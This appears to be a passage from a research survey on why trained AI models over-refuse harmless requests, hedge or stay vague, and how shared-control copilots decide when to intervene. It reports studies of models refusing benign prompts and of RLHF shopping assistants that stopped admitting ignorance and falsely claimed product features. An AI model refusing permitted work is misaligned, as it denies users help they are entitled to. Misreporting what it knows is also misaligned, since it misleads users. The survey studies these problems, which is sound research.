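The measured similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was high and hardly changed. Lu and colleagues therefore added a training stage before training on refusals, using a *contrastive* loss that pushes the network's internal representations of the two groups apart. They compared this method with adding harmless lookalikes to the ordinary safety training. The table gives the share of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that each model answered.

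| Model | Ordinary safety training | With harmless lookalikes added | With the contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

Safety on harmful prompts rose from 72 to 81 percent for the smallest model and fell by one or two points for the others. The method lowered the Llama model's accuracy on one set of science questions from 45 to 39 percent, and a judge model rated the two larger models' ordinary versions higher in slightly more than half of comparisons.

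The researchers measured the similarity directly and found that it fell substantially. The accompanying proof doesn't guarantee this, because it only puts an upper limit on the similarity, which can stay the same when that limit is lowered. Reducing the similarity reduced over-refusal without any change to the later safety training, which is good evidence that similarity matters. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the contrastive stage also showed the models 500 extra harmful prompts.

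### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the parts of harmful prompts that models wrongly associate with refusal. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else, and they call what remains a *refusal trigger*. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening a cabinet and retrieving documents legally.

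Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 that others had modified to refuse less refused 3.6 percent of these harmless prompts. After learning to imitate refusals, with harmless examples given four-fifths of the training weight, it refused 71 percent. As the researchers rewrote the triggers to be less like the originals, the refusal rate fell gradually, reaching 45 percent for the least similar versions. This is what one would expect if refusal spreads by similarity.

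Next they changed the harmless examples, training some models on about 22,000 general instructions with answers and others on only 248 harmless prompts that resembled the triggers. They also tried a version of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule checked whether each response was harmful. The table shows the Llama 3 model's refusal rates on harmless prompts.

| Test | Before | Imitation, general examples | Imitation, similar examples | Rewards, general examples | Rewards, similar examples |
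|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| General conversation | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

A few hundred harmless examples that resembled harmful requests reduced over-refusal far more than thousands of general examples did, much as correcting the weight of "kill" requires harmless prompts that contain the word. They also made the models less safe. On one test of the reward-trained model, 8 percent of harmful requests succeeded with the general examples and 25 percent with the similar ones, so part of the reduction in over-refusal may reflect a weaker tendency to refuse any request.

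Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but their results show this only for the reward-trained Llama 3 model in general conversation and for a Llama 2 model, trained with a variant of imitation, on the harmless half of JailbreakBench. They detect refusals by searching for phrases. Jordan's comparison suggests that this method could shift the measured refusal rate by several points or more, which is too little to explain a jump from 17 to 98 percent.

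Imitation with general examples made the model refuse almost everything, including school mathematics. Reward training produced nearly as many refusals on OR-Bench-Hard but none on mathematics. If rewards had taught the model to avoid acting whenever outcomes were uncertain, it might also have refused some mathematics problems, since it can easily get those wrong. But the reward was based on harm, not mistakes, so the lack of mathematics refusals is only weak evidence against a general avoidance of uncertain tasks.

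### When refusal is the cheaper mistake

Suppose a model can't tell whether a request is harmful and gives it a probability h of being so. Answering a harmless request earns 1, answering a harmful one costs C, and refusing earns 0. The model should answer only if

$$(1-h) - hC > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad h < \frac{1}{1+C}$$

If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a good answer is useful, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 percent. This is Chow's rule applied to harm instead of error. Given 100 requests that each carry a 2 percent chance of harm, the model would refuse all of them, although about 98 are harmless.

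A benchmark would count those 98 refusals as errors. Under the definition used for the building assistant, they are warranted if the developer intends such a large penalty and the model can't distinguish the requests any better. They stop being warranted if the prompt contains enough information to rule out harm.

Developers accept that safeguards will sometimes hinder harmless users. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they can cause friction for harmless users. OpenAI also says its later model, GPT-6 Astra, can refuse more readily when a user is flagged as high risk. This fits the rule above, because a request from such a user has a higher h. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 likewise describes a deliberately wide safety margin that will block some harmless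 uses in cybersecurity.

Models that handle harmful prompts more safely also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. *SSP-Bench* found a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 percent on safety but answered only 78 to 84 percent of the harmless prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also over-refuses more.

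Unequal penalties and the spread of refusal by similarity both predict this correlation, so it can't distinguish between them. The penalty also can't fully explain how often models refuse harmless requests. Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 both refused every one of Weidener and colleagues' clearly dangerous prompts, but one refused 3 percent of the harmless prompts and the other refused 91 percent.

The two causes probably reinforce each other, because a severe penalty leads to the most needless refusals when a model is bad at telling harmful and harmless prompts apart. With a penalty of 99, a model that estimates a 5 percent chance of harm for every lookalike will refuse them all. If better training lowers that estimate to 0.1 percent, the model should answer them all under the same penalty.

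### Is there evidence for reward noise?

None of these experiments reduced reward noise while keeping average rewards the same, so they provide no direct evidence that noise causes over-refusal.

Refusals are much alike and probably get similar scores, while judges may disagree about an answer on a sensitive topic. For a policy gradient, this disagreement would not by itself favour refusal on average, because the average update depends on the average reward and not on its spread. Suppose four judges in five give an answer 1 and the fifth gives it −1, while a refusal always gets 0. The answer averages 0.6, so training favours answering. If the fifth judge gives −9 instead, the average falls to −1 and training favours refusal. A constant score of −1 would have the same average effect, so the cause would be the large penalty.

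A reward model's errors can also be consistently biased. If it regularly scores harmless answers about Python processes as dangerous, their average score falls, and averaging over more scores from the same model wouldn't remove the bias.

The mix of training prompts can also be enough to teach a model to refuse. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a model on harmful and harmless prompts together to keep it from collapsing into strict refusals. On harmful prompts, their reward for the final answer is close to 1 if the answer is safe. A model trained only on harmful prompts could therefore get nearly the maximum reward by refusing every time, even if the scores had no noise.

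### What competing rewards and safe-completions reveal

Kim and Kumar's main proposal is about how to assign credit within a single reply. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and usually one reward for the final result applies to both the thinking and the answer. Kim and Kumar argue that this is too coarse, and that models often use the reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision they have already made.

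They therefore reward the reasoning and the final answer separately. Broadly, one reward encourages the model to explore risky readings of a harmful request in its reasoning, and the other encourages a safe final answer. The aim is to help the model recognize when a request also has a harmless reading. When they combined the two rewards into a single score for the whole output, training was unstable or the answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. With separate rewards, their 1.5-billion-parameter model achieved the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size that they tested.

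This result is the closest to the credit problems that can make an assistant passive. It suggests that a coarse outcome signal can contribute to over-refusal. But the new rewards also changed what the model was rewarded for, so the improvement doesn't show that noise caused the over-refusal.

OpenAI's *safe-completions* training grades the safety and helpfulness of the answer, whereas the older approach taught the model to decide between answering and refusing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was much more helpful than the refusal-trained model o3 and also safer, especially on *dual-use* prompts, which have both harmless and harmful applications. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, but OpenAI reports similar improvements from controlled internal experiments.

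A small example shows why this could reduce over-refusal. Suppose a request has a 0.3 chance of being harmful, and a full answer scores 1 if the request is harmless and −4 if it is harmful. A full answer then scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average, so refusing, which scores 0, is better. Suppose the model can also give a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, which scores 0.5 if the request is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. Its average score is 0.35, so the model should give that answer, even though the penalty and the amount of noise are the same.

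Safe-completions resemble the building assistant's option to ask a question, which can make doing nothing unjustified. Both help by adding an intermediate action where the original options were too limited. But safe-completions haven't eliminated over-refusal. GPT-5.5, a later model in the same family, still refused 58 percent of the human-protein prompts in RefusalBench.

### The comparison with a passive assistant

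Over-refusal is worth comparing with learned passivity mainly because what a model learns from one kind of case can stop it from acting in another. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a model learned from hard questions to stay silent on easy ones it could answer. Similarly, a model trained on harmful prompts can learn to refuse harmless ones it used to answer. In both cases, the model uses the same parameters for decisions that should be separate.

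Refusals can also persist during reward training. If every sampled reply to a prompt is a refusal, the training has no successful answer to reinforce. Jordan asked the models each refused harmless prompt four more times and counted the prompts that drew both refusals and answers. The share was 2 to 15 percent, depending on the model, or 22 to 35 percent under a looser count. A first refusal was usually stable, so further reward training might have few answers to reinforce.

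The similarity is clearest in agents that decide whether to carry out an action. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested models in 30 configurations on workplace scenarios. The models held back in 28.1 percent of the cases where they should have acted, but acted in only 1.0 percent of the cases where they should have held back. We would expect this gap from a passive assistant, but also from one penalized more for harmful actions than for needless inaction. The choice of scenarios may have widened the gap, because 51 of the 106 scenarios test for wrongly holding back and only 25 test for wrongly acting.

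The main objection to the comparison is that over-refusal can arise without training on outcomes. Lu and colleagues produced it by training models to imitate 1,000 example refusals, with no rewards. The models had no partner whose moves could obscure their own contribution, and they didn't have to learn through failure that acting led to bad results.

Over-refusal is also more selective than the building assistants' inaction. Xue and colleagues' reward-trained model refused nearly all OR-Bench-Hard prompts but kept solving mathematics problems, whereas the PPO building assistants mostly stopped placing useful blocks anywhere. In commercial systems, a separate filter may make the decision, in which case the refusal doesn't come from a passive policy.

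If the claim is that noisy rewards cause both problems, the objection is stronger than the analogy. The analogy still has some use for the narrower claim that training on one group of cases can suppress useful action in another. This claim applies to imitation as well as reinforcement learning, and it is a reason to examine the examples that share features with harmful prompts.

### Testing the causes of refusal

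Whether the null action, refusal, got more reward than answering early in training depends on the prompts. On harmful prompts, refusal usually got more because developers designed the rewards that way. On harmless prompts, a good answer should have got more, unless the reward model misclassified it as harmful. The question doesn't apply to Lu and colleagues' models because they learned to refuse without rewards.

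The models in the refusal-trigger study could do much of what they later declined. Before safety training, the Llama 3 model refused no school mathematics problems and only 17 percent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. These figures don't show whether its answers were good, but learning to imitate refusals probably didn't remove its ability to do mathematics. For a commercial system such as Fable, the best check would be to send the same harmless prompts to Mythos and compare the answers.

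In these experiments, demonstrations were enough to produce over-refusal, and reward training could produce it too. Filters and standing instructions are further causes in commercial models. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative standing instructions on five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 27 to 87 points. A refusal rate measured with one set of instructions may therefore be weak evidence of what a model learned in training.

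The effect of noise remains untested. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same prompts, with several independent judges scoring each answer. One copy would receive a single randomly chosen score as its reward, and the other would receive the average of all the scores. Both rewards would be the same on average, but averaging the scores of 20 judges with independent errors would reduce the variance of the noise from their disagreements to a twentieth. The experiment should use a policy gradient that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, because that division would also change the size of the updates.

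If noise matters, the copy with averaged scores should refuse fewer harmless lookalikes but just as many harmful prompts. If the cause is similarity or unequal penalties, the two copies should refuse about equally often.

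## Excessive hedging

Hedging fits the idea of a null action less well than refusal does, because a hedged reply usually contains an answer. The word "hedging" also covers several different habits. Suppose someone asks a chat model whether their tomato plants will survive outside tonight, and the model has a forecast with a low of 4 °C.

| Form | Example reply | Null action? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | "Probably. It should stay above freezing, but there's perhaps a one in ten chance of ground frost." | No |
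| Vagueness | "Many factors can affect how tomato plants cope with cool nights." | Yes |
| Protective disclaimer | "They should survive, but I'm not a gardener, so please consult a professional." | Only if it replaces the answer |
| Clarifying question | "Are they sheltered, or in an open spot where frost settles?" | No, if the reply could change the advice |

The gardener learns nothing from the vague reply. A disclaimer that a model attaches to every answer also doesn't help the reader tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

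Hedging is excessive when the wording conveys less confidence than the answer deserves. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) lists hedging phrases with the range of confidence each conveys, as estimated by a group of language models. By this measure, a model hedges too much if it uses a phrase that conveys 40 percent confidence for answers that are right 90 percent of the time.

Heavy hedging can have almost the same effect as abstaining. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game about capital cities. They gained a point for relying on a program's correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for choosing to look it up later. When a reply began with an expression of doubt, about 90 percent chose to look it up, so a correct answer phrased this way usually earned them nothing.

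Needless hedging did less lasting harm in the game than misplaced confidence. When the program hedged five correct answers early on, players made the right choice 66 percent of the time during that part and 98 percent of the time later, once its hedging matched the accuracy of its answers. When the program instead gave five confident wrong answers, players reached only 86 percent later.

### Do raters reward confidence?

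DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that human raters reward confident, fluent answers and penalize "I don't know", so RLHF teaches models to sound sure. The essay is philosophical and relies on other people's studies and a few chat transcripts. Other researchers' measurements support part of the claim, but they show a dislike of hedging more clearly than a liking for confidence.

Zhou and colleagues searched datasets of human preferences for expressions of doubt and found them in 4.47 percent of the texts that raters chose and 5.02 percent of those they rejected. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in the rejected texts. A reward model trained on such data showed a much larger gap. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families expressed doubt more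 often than certainty before RLHF, and the reverse afterwards.

Newer reward models penalize hedging too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. When only the correct answer had this prefix, the models were on average 22.6 percentage points less likely to score it above a wrong one. The smallest drop, 9.4 points, was in the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

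On school mathematics problems, a leading reward model scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time. It scored plainly stated wrong answers above hedged wrong ones more than 99 percent of the time. A chat model trained on these scores would learn to sound sure even when doubt was warranted. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar bias in language models that judge answers directly. Every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked down expressions of uncertainty.

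An assistant can become vaguer while admitting ignorance less often. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When a version of Llama 3 had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it admitted this in 62.3 percent of cases before the training and 9.7 percent afterwards. The share of these cases in which it claimed that the product had the feature rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. The use of "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, rose too, by 26.8 percent.

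The first result is more secure because the researchers controlled what the assistant knew. The second depends on a language model to recognize weasel words. The model's judgments mostly matched those of the majority of human raters, but the raters often disagreed with one another about every kind of evasive language in the study.

### More hedging in a vision-language model

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, November 2026) found the opposite effect on hedging. The researchers took 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and changed their style but not their claims, for example by replacing "there is" with "there appears to be". Three judge models scored the edited answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average. The edits also added an opening phrase and a sentence of filler,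 so hedging may not account for the whole increase.

They then examined pairs of answers that GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Finally, they trained the model on pairs rated this way, using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. After training, the model used "appears to be" and similar phrases 1,252 times on AMBER, a test of image descriptions, up from 649. Total hedges rose 2.3-fold across three tests.

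These totals don't adjust for answer length, so longer answers may explain some of the increase. They also don't show that the hedging was excessive. Before training, the judges had flagged more than half of the model's 96 answers as containing invented details, so there was good reason for its answers to be less certain. To tell whether the new hedges were warranted, researchers would need to check whether they appeared mainly on claims that were wrong.

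Wording may partly explain the conflict with the text studies. "I'm not entirely sure" draws attention to the speaker's ignorance, while "appears to be" can sound like careful observation. The tasks also differed. A short factual answer is either right or wrong, but an image description contains many claims, and the judges were looking for invented ones. This explanation is untested, and a fair test would show the same judges both phrases on both tasks.

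### Do reward models favour vagueness?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied vagueness, meaning many broad claims with little detail. For each of 100 questions about language-processing research, 78 of them written by people, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to be vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to be more specific at roughly the same length. The study compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

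Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61 percent of the time on average. Their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the comparisons, which is worse than chance. The human raters were the researchers, because the questions required expertise. They agreed with each other fairly well, but they knew what the study was about. The results may not extend beyond technical questions.

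The researchers suggest that reward models may learn to prefer vague answers because vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters penalize them less. To correct this, they created 1,000 training pairs in which a vague answer lost to a better one. Retraining on these pairs reduced the preference for vague answers by 29.8 percentage points and the disagreement with people by 22.7 points. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9.4 to 36.0 points.

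The study is consistent with the penalty for "I'm not entirely sure", because an answer can be vague without expressing doubt, as the reply about tomato plants was. A reward model that penalizes admitted doubt and rewards broad claims would push a chat model towards confident vagueness, much like the shopping assistants'.

### How a judge's taste becomes a habit

A small preference in the judge can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose a reward model scores hedged answers 0.2 points higher than otherwise identical plain ones. Under the usual model of preferences, the hedged answer then wins 55 percent of comparisons.

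With a KL anchor of strength β, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the starting model and r is the score of answer y to prompt x. Training therefore multiplies the odds that the model hedges by e^(0.2/β). The table shows the result for a model that hedged 20 percent of its answers before training.

| Anchor strength β | Hedged answers if hedging scores 0.2 more | Hedged answers if hedging scores 0.2 less |
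|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.5% |

The same process can therefore increase hedging in one model and almost eliminate it in another, depending on the judge. The calculation holds even when the scores are not noisy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to explain why models come to agree too readily with users, but its main theorem applies to any trait. When training is weak, a trait becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average than those that don't, but when training is strong, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average. Training can amplify a trait only if it already appears in some of the starting model's answers.

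Choosing the best of several answers has a similar effect. If a model hedges 20 percent of the time and the judge always slightly favours hedged answers over otherwise equal ones, the best of eight such answers will be hedged 83 percent of the time.

Because GRPO scales rewards within each group, a slight preference for hedging can have the same effect as a strong one. In a group of four plain answers that score 0.80 and four hedged ones that score 0.82, the hedged answers get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones get −1. In practice, other differences between the answers would usually weaken this effect.

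A reward model can also learn to favour hedging by accident. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained one on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, labelling the politer answer in each pair as better. The correlation between the model's scores and the use of hedging words rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

### Does a narrower spread of scores favour hedging?

A model might instead hedge because hedging protects it from very low scores. Suppose a plain answer scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a hedge moves both scores halfway to zero. If the answer has a chance q of being right, it scores 2q − 1 on average when plain and q − ½ when hedged. For a model that hedges with probability p, the average policy-gradient update towards hedging is proportional to

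$$p(1-p)\big[(q-\tfrac12)-(2q-1)\big] = p(1-p)\big(\tfrac12-q\big)$$

Training therefore favours hedging only when the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. At q = 0.6, hedging reduces the variance of the score from 0.96 to 0.24 but also reduces the average from 0.2 to 0.1, so training favours the plain answer. At q = 0.5, both versions average zero, so the average update is zero even though the hedged scores vary much less.

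The spread of scores does matter if developers build risk aversion into the objective. At q = 0.6, subtracting a quarter of the variance from the mean score gives −0.04 for the plain answer and 0.04 for the hedged one, so hedging becomes the better choice. The hot stove effect can also lead simple learners to avoid plain answers, because the scores for those answers vary more.

Judges can also favor hedging by punishing confident mistakes more severely. If a wrong answer scores −3 when plain and −1 when hedged, and right answers still score 1 and 0.5, then at q = 0.6 the plain answer averages −0.6 and the hedged one −0.1. The hedged answer then wins because its average score is higher, not because its scores vary less.

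Under the KL-anchored objective, a wide spread in the scores of plain answers can even reduce hedging. Suppose half of the plain answers score 0.2 and half score −0.2, while every hedged answer scores 0, so the averages are equal. With β = 0.1, the exponential weights average 3.76 for the plain answers and 1 for the hedged ones, so ideal training reduces hedging from 20 to 6 percent. This happens because training can favor the better plain answers, while the hedged answers all score the same. The reward model must consistently score good plain answers above bad ones for this to work. Random disagreement between judges about the same answer wouldn't have this effect once the reward model had averaged it out.

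### Training models to ask

A clarifying question usually helps only after the user replies. A judge who sees a single response may therefore score the question below a direct answer, even if asking would have led to a better result. Standard RLHF compares only the last messages. Lambert notes that letting raters write the prompts and compare responses throughout a conversation is harder, because the conversation must continue in real time.

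*Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that models still seldom ask clarifying questions. According to *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), they often pick one plausible reading of an ambiguous question and answer that. These observations fit the idea that scoring single replies discourages asking, but they don't show how much of the behavior comes from the scoring and how much from the examples used in imitation training.

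Developers can design single-reply training to reward clarification. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang), for example, uses a small verifier model to compare the chat model's explanation of what a problem is missing with a reference, so no user has to reply. One problem asks for x² + y without defining y. The method works when developers know in advance what is missing, but they often don't when a real user's goal is unclear.

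Another approach is to simulate the rest of the conversation. In *Let Me Clarify*, Zhang and colleagues use simulated users to reply to candidate questions and score each question by the accuracy of the final answer. They then use DPO to train the model to ask only when needed. As in an assistance game, a question gets credit for what happens later.

*Clarification Is Not Enough* found that training on examples could teach models to ask about ambiguous questions, but answering correctly after the clarification remained the bottleneck. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a related weakness in models trained by reinforcement learning on single replies, which solved problems well but often repeated the same answer when told to try again. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct answers across attempts fell from 38.0 to 15.4 percent.

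Longer training conversations don't always help either. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared single-turn and multi-turn training of a 3-billion-parameter model. The two versions did about equally well over eight turns, but the multi-turn version did worse when it had only one turn. The extra turns gave basic feedback on reasoning problems, not new information about what a user wanted, so the result is weak evidence against training models to clarify goals.

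A model can also ask questions badly. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of when to ask, warns against asking repeatedly, asking the user for the final answer, and listing every possible meaning before asking a question. When someone asks where the City-County Building is, "Which city?" is enough. Rewarding the final result, with a small penalty per turn, would avoid the needless questions that a reward for every question would encourage.

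### Testing the explanations

The four tests give different results for different kinds of hedging. In the vision-language study, the judges scored the restyled answers higher, so hedging probably had an advantage from the start. In most of the text studies, admitting doubt scored worse. Reward models favoured vague answers to technical questions, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a chat model on those scores to see whether it became vaguer.

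The vision-language model often made claims without hedging before training, but it is unknown whether it could still do so reliably afterwards. Researchers could ask it to answer without hedging and check each claim against the image. If nearly all the claims it had previously hedged were correct, the hedging was excessive.

No experiment has reduced the noise in the scores while keeping their averages the same. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues came closest when they replaced the judge's ratings with a measure of how well the image supported each answer. The preferred answers then contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. But the new measure changed which answers counted as better, so the result supports the explanation based on the judge's taste and provides little evidence about the effect of noise.

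The extra hedging did arise during preference training, although the model hedged in 79 percent of its AMBER answers before that training. The training method is also evidence against learned passivity. The main experiment used DPO on a fixed collection of answers written by other models. The model's choices didn't affect which examples it saw, so avoiding plain answers couldn't have taken away its chance to learn that they work.

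The comparison of single and averaged scores suggested for refusals would also work for hedging, with a third copy of the model added. This copy would be trained on averaged scores, corrected so that hedged and plain versions of the same claim score equally. If only the third copy hedged less, the cause would be the judge's preference for hedged claims. If averaging alone reduced the hedging, noise would be part of the cause.

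## Shared control of robots and vehicles

In shared control, a person and a program operate the same machine. For example, a driver-assistance system nudges the steering wheel, or a program steadies a drone while someone flies it. Researchers often call the person the pilot and the program the copilot. Like the building assistant, the copilot usually isn't given the person's goal, which here is where the machine should go.

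A copilot takes the null action when it leaves the pilot's command unchanged, whether or not the machine is moving. A copilot that holds a car in place by cancelling every command from its driver is therefore intervening all the time.

### How a copilot combines two commands

Suppose a drone is descending too fast towards two landing pads, one on the left and one on the right, while drifting right at 0.2 metres per second. Based on the pilot's movements so far, the copilot estimates a probability of 0.7 that the pilot is aiming for the pad on the right. The table shows scores from 0 to 10 for four possible commands.

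| Command | Score if the goal is the left pad | Score if it is the right pad | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's own command | 2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Same direction, slower descent | 3 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Steer right at 1 m/s | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Steer left at 1 m/s | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |

*Policy blending*, which Dragan and Srinivasa set out in 2013, mixes the pilot's command with the copilot's best command for the likeliest goal:

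$$a = (1-w)\,a_{\text{pilot}} + w\,a_{\text{copilot}}$$

The weight w rises with the copilot's confidence in its guess. If w is 0.4, the drone moves right at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52 metres per second. If the designers keep w at zero until confidence reaches 0.8, the drone keeps drifting at 0.2 metres per second.

Javdani and colleagues' 2015 method averages over the possible goals instead of committing to one. According to Backman, Kulić and Chung's summary in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), the copilot works out the best command for each goal and weights it by that goal's probability. Here that gives 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 metres per second to the right. At even odds the two sideways movements would cancel out, but the copilot would still slow the descent if that suited both pads. It can therefore help with whatever the goals have in common before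 it knows which one is right.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from the pilot's command instead. Their copilot rules out bad commands and picks whichever of the rest is closest to the pilot's. A command a is good enough if its expected return Q satisfies

$$Q(a) - Q_{\min} \;\ge\; (1-\tau)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$$

where τ is the copilot's tolerance for imperfect piloting. In the example, Q runs from 3 to 7. With τ = 0.6, a command needs 4.6 points, so the pilot's command stands. With τ = 0.4 it needs 5.4, and the copilot slows the descent. With τ = 0.2 it needs 6.2, and the copilot steers right. At τ = 1 the copilot never intervenes. In most of their experiments the copilot calculated no explicit probabilities for the goals. Its network took the pilot's command as an extra input and learned from rewards what it implied.

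In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020), the copilot adds a correction to the pilot's command. It is trained to make the smallest correction that keeps the expected return above a threshold. That return covers only what matters whatever the pilot's goal is, such as not crashing. This copilot would slow the drone if the descent was dangerous, but its training would not teach it to steer towards either pad.

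*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes the strictest rule, under which the copilot's command replaces the pilot's only if it is better for every possible goal. The slower descent qualifies because it scores higher than the pilot's command for both the left pad (3 against 2) and the right pad (7 against 6). Steering right doesn't qualify, because it would be worse if the pilot wanted the left pad.

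### Caution by design

The designers gave each of these rules a setting or condition that makes the copilot hold back. Under McMahan and colleagues' rule, an unlikely goal can block an intervention just as a likely one can. If the copilot in the example were 99 percent sure that the pilot wanted the right-hand pad, steering right would have an expected value of 9.9 and the pilot's command about 6.0, yet the copilot would still not intervene. That inaction isn't justified by expected value, but training didn't cause it. McMahan and colleagues suggest removing unlikely goals from the comparison.

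Other designers limit or penalize interventions. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) tests two ways of doing this. The first is a budget, a fixed number of overrides per game. Once the copilot has used them all, the pilot's command always stands, and the copilot loses points for any further attempt to override. The second is a penalty λ for every override, which makes overriding worthwhile only when it raises the expected return by more than λ.

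In the example, steering right gains 2.2 points over the pilot's command, and slowing the descent, a gentler correction, gains 1.0. With λ = 1.5, the copilot would steer right but would never slow the descent. With λ = 3, it would not intervene at all. A flat penalty is the same for a small correction as for a full takeover, so it favours a few large interventions over many small ones. Schaff and Walter avoid this by penalizing the size of the correction.

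It is hard to know in advance what λ should be, so Tan and colleagues also let training adjust it towards a target rate c:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(I - c)$$

Here η is a step size, and I is 1 when the copilot overrides the pilot and 0 when it doesn't. With a target of 10 percent, the penalty rises nine times as much after an override as it falls after a step without one, so it stops drifting when the copilot overrides one command in ten.

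A penalty on the size of a correction also works as a hidden confidence threshold. In Backman and colleagues' 2022 study, the drone flew at the average of the pilot's and the copilot's commands. The copilot lost 0.375 points per step for each metre per second of difference between the two, and 12 points for each metre by which the drone missed its target. Suppose the copilot wants to shift the landing point by 30 centimetres. A difference of 0.5 metres per second moves the drone at half that speed, so the shift takes six steps of a fifth of a second and costs about 1.1 points. If the shift is in the right direction it saves 3.6 points, and if it is in the wrong direction it loses 3.6. It therefore pays only if the copilot is at least 66 percent sure of the direction. (The calculation leaves out the other rewards, such as a bonus for landing with all four legs on a platform.)

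Designers can also penalize waiting. *From Novice to Skilled* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2023) describes a later copilot that also helped pilots photograph platforms. Once the pilot asked for a photograph, the copilot received a penalty at every step until it took one, and the penalty grew by 7 percent each step. After ten seconds, the penalty was about 29 times its starting value.

### What the copilots achieved

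Most copilots in these studies helped people a great deal. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. McMahan and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags, and the other studies used real drones.

| Task | People | Alone | With a copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, copilot always active | 8 | 14.0% | 68.2% |
| Lunar Lander, copilot active only when better for every goal | 8 | 14.0% | 91.7% |
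| Landing a drone, 2022 study | 28 | 51.4% | 98.2% |
| Landing a drone that can also rotate | 29 | 16.7% | 96.0% |
| Photographing a platform | 29 | 54.3% | 96.6% |

The last two figures for flying alone come from ten participants who returned a week later.

McMahan and colleagues' always-active copilot often stopped people from landing at all. With it, 13.8 percent of games ran out of time, and another 14.4 percent ended with a landing in the wrong place. Their selective rule almost eliminated both problems, but 8.2 percent of games ended in a crash, compared with 3.6 percent with the always-active copilot.

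In their tests with simulated pilots, copilots that helped selectively also did better than one trained with a penalty. With a pilot who sometimes acted at random, a copilot trained with Tan and colleagues' penalty landed 58 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a copilot with a similar network that followed the selective rule. On a simulated robot arm, the selective copilot did slightly worse when there were more possible goals, but never significantly worse than the pilot alone, even with a thousand goals.

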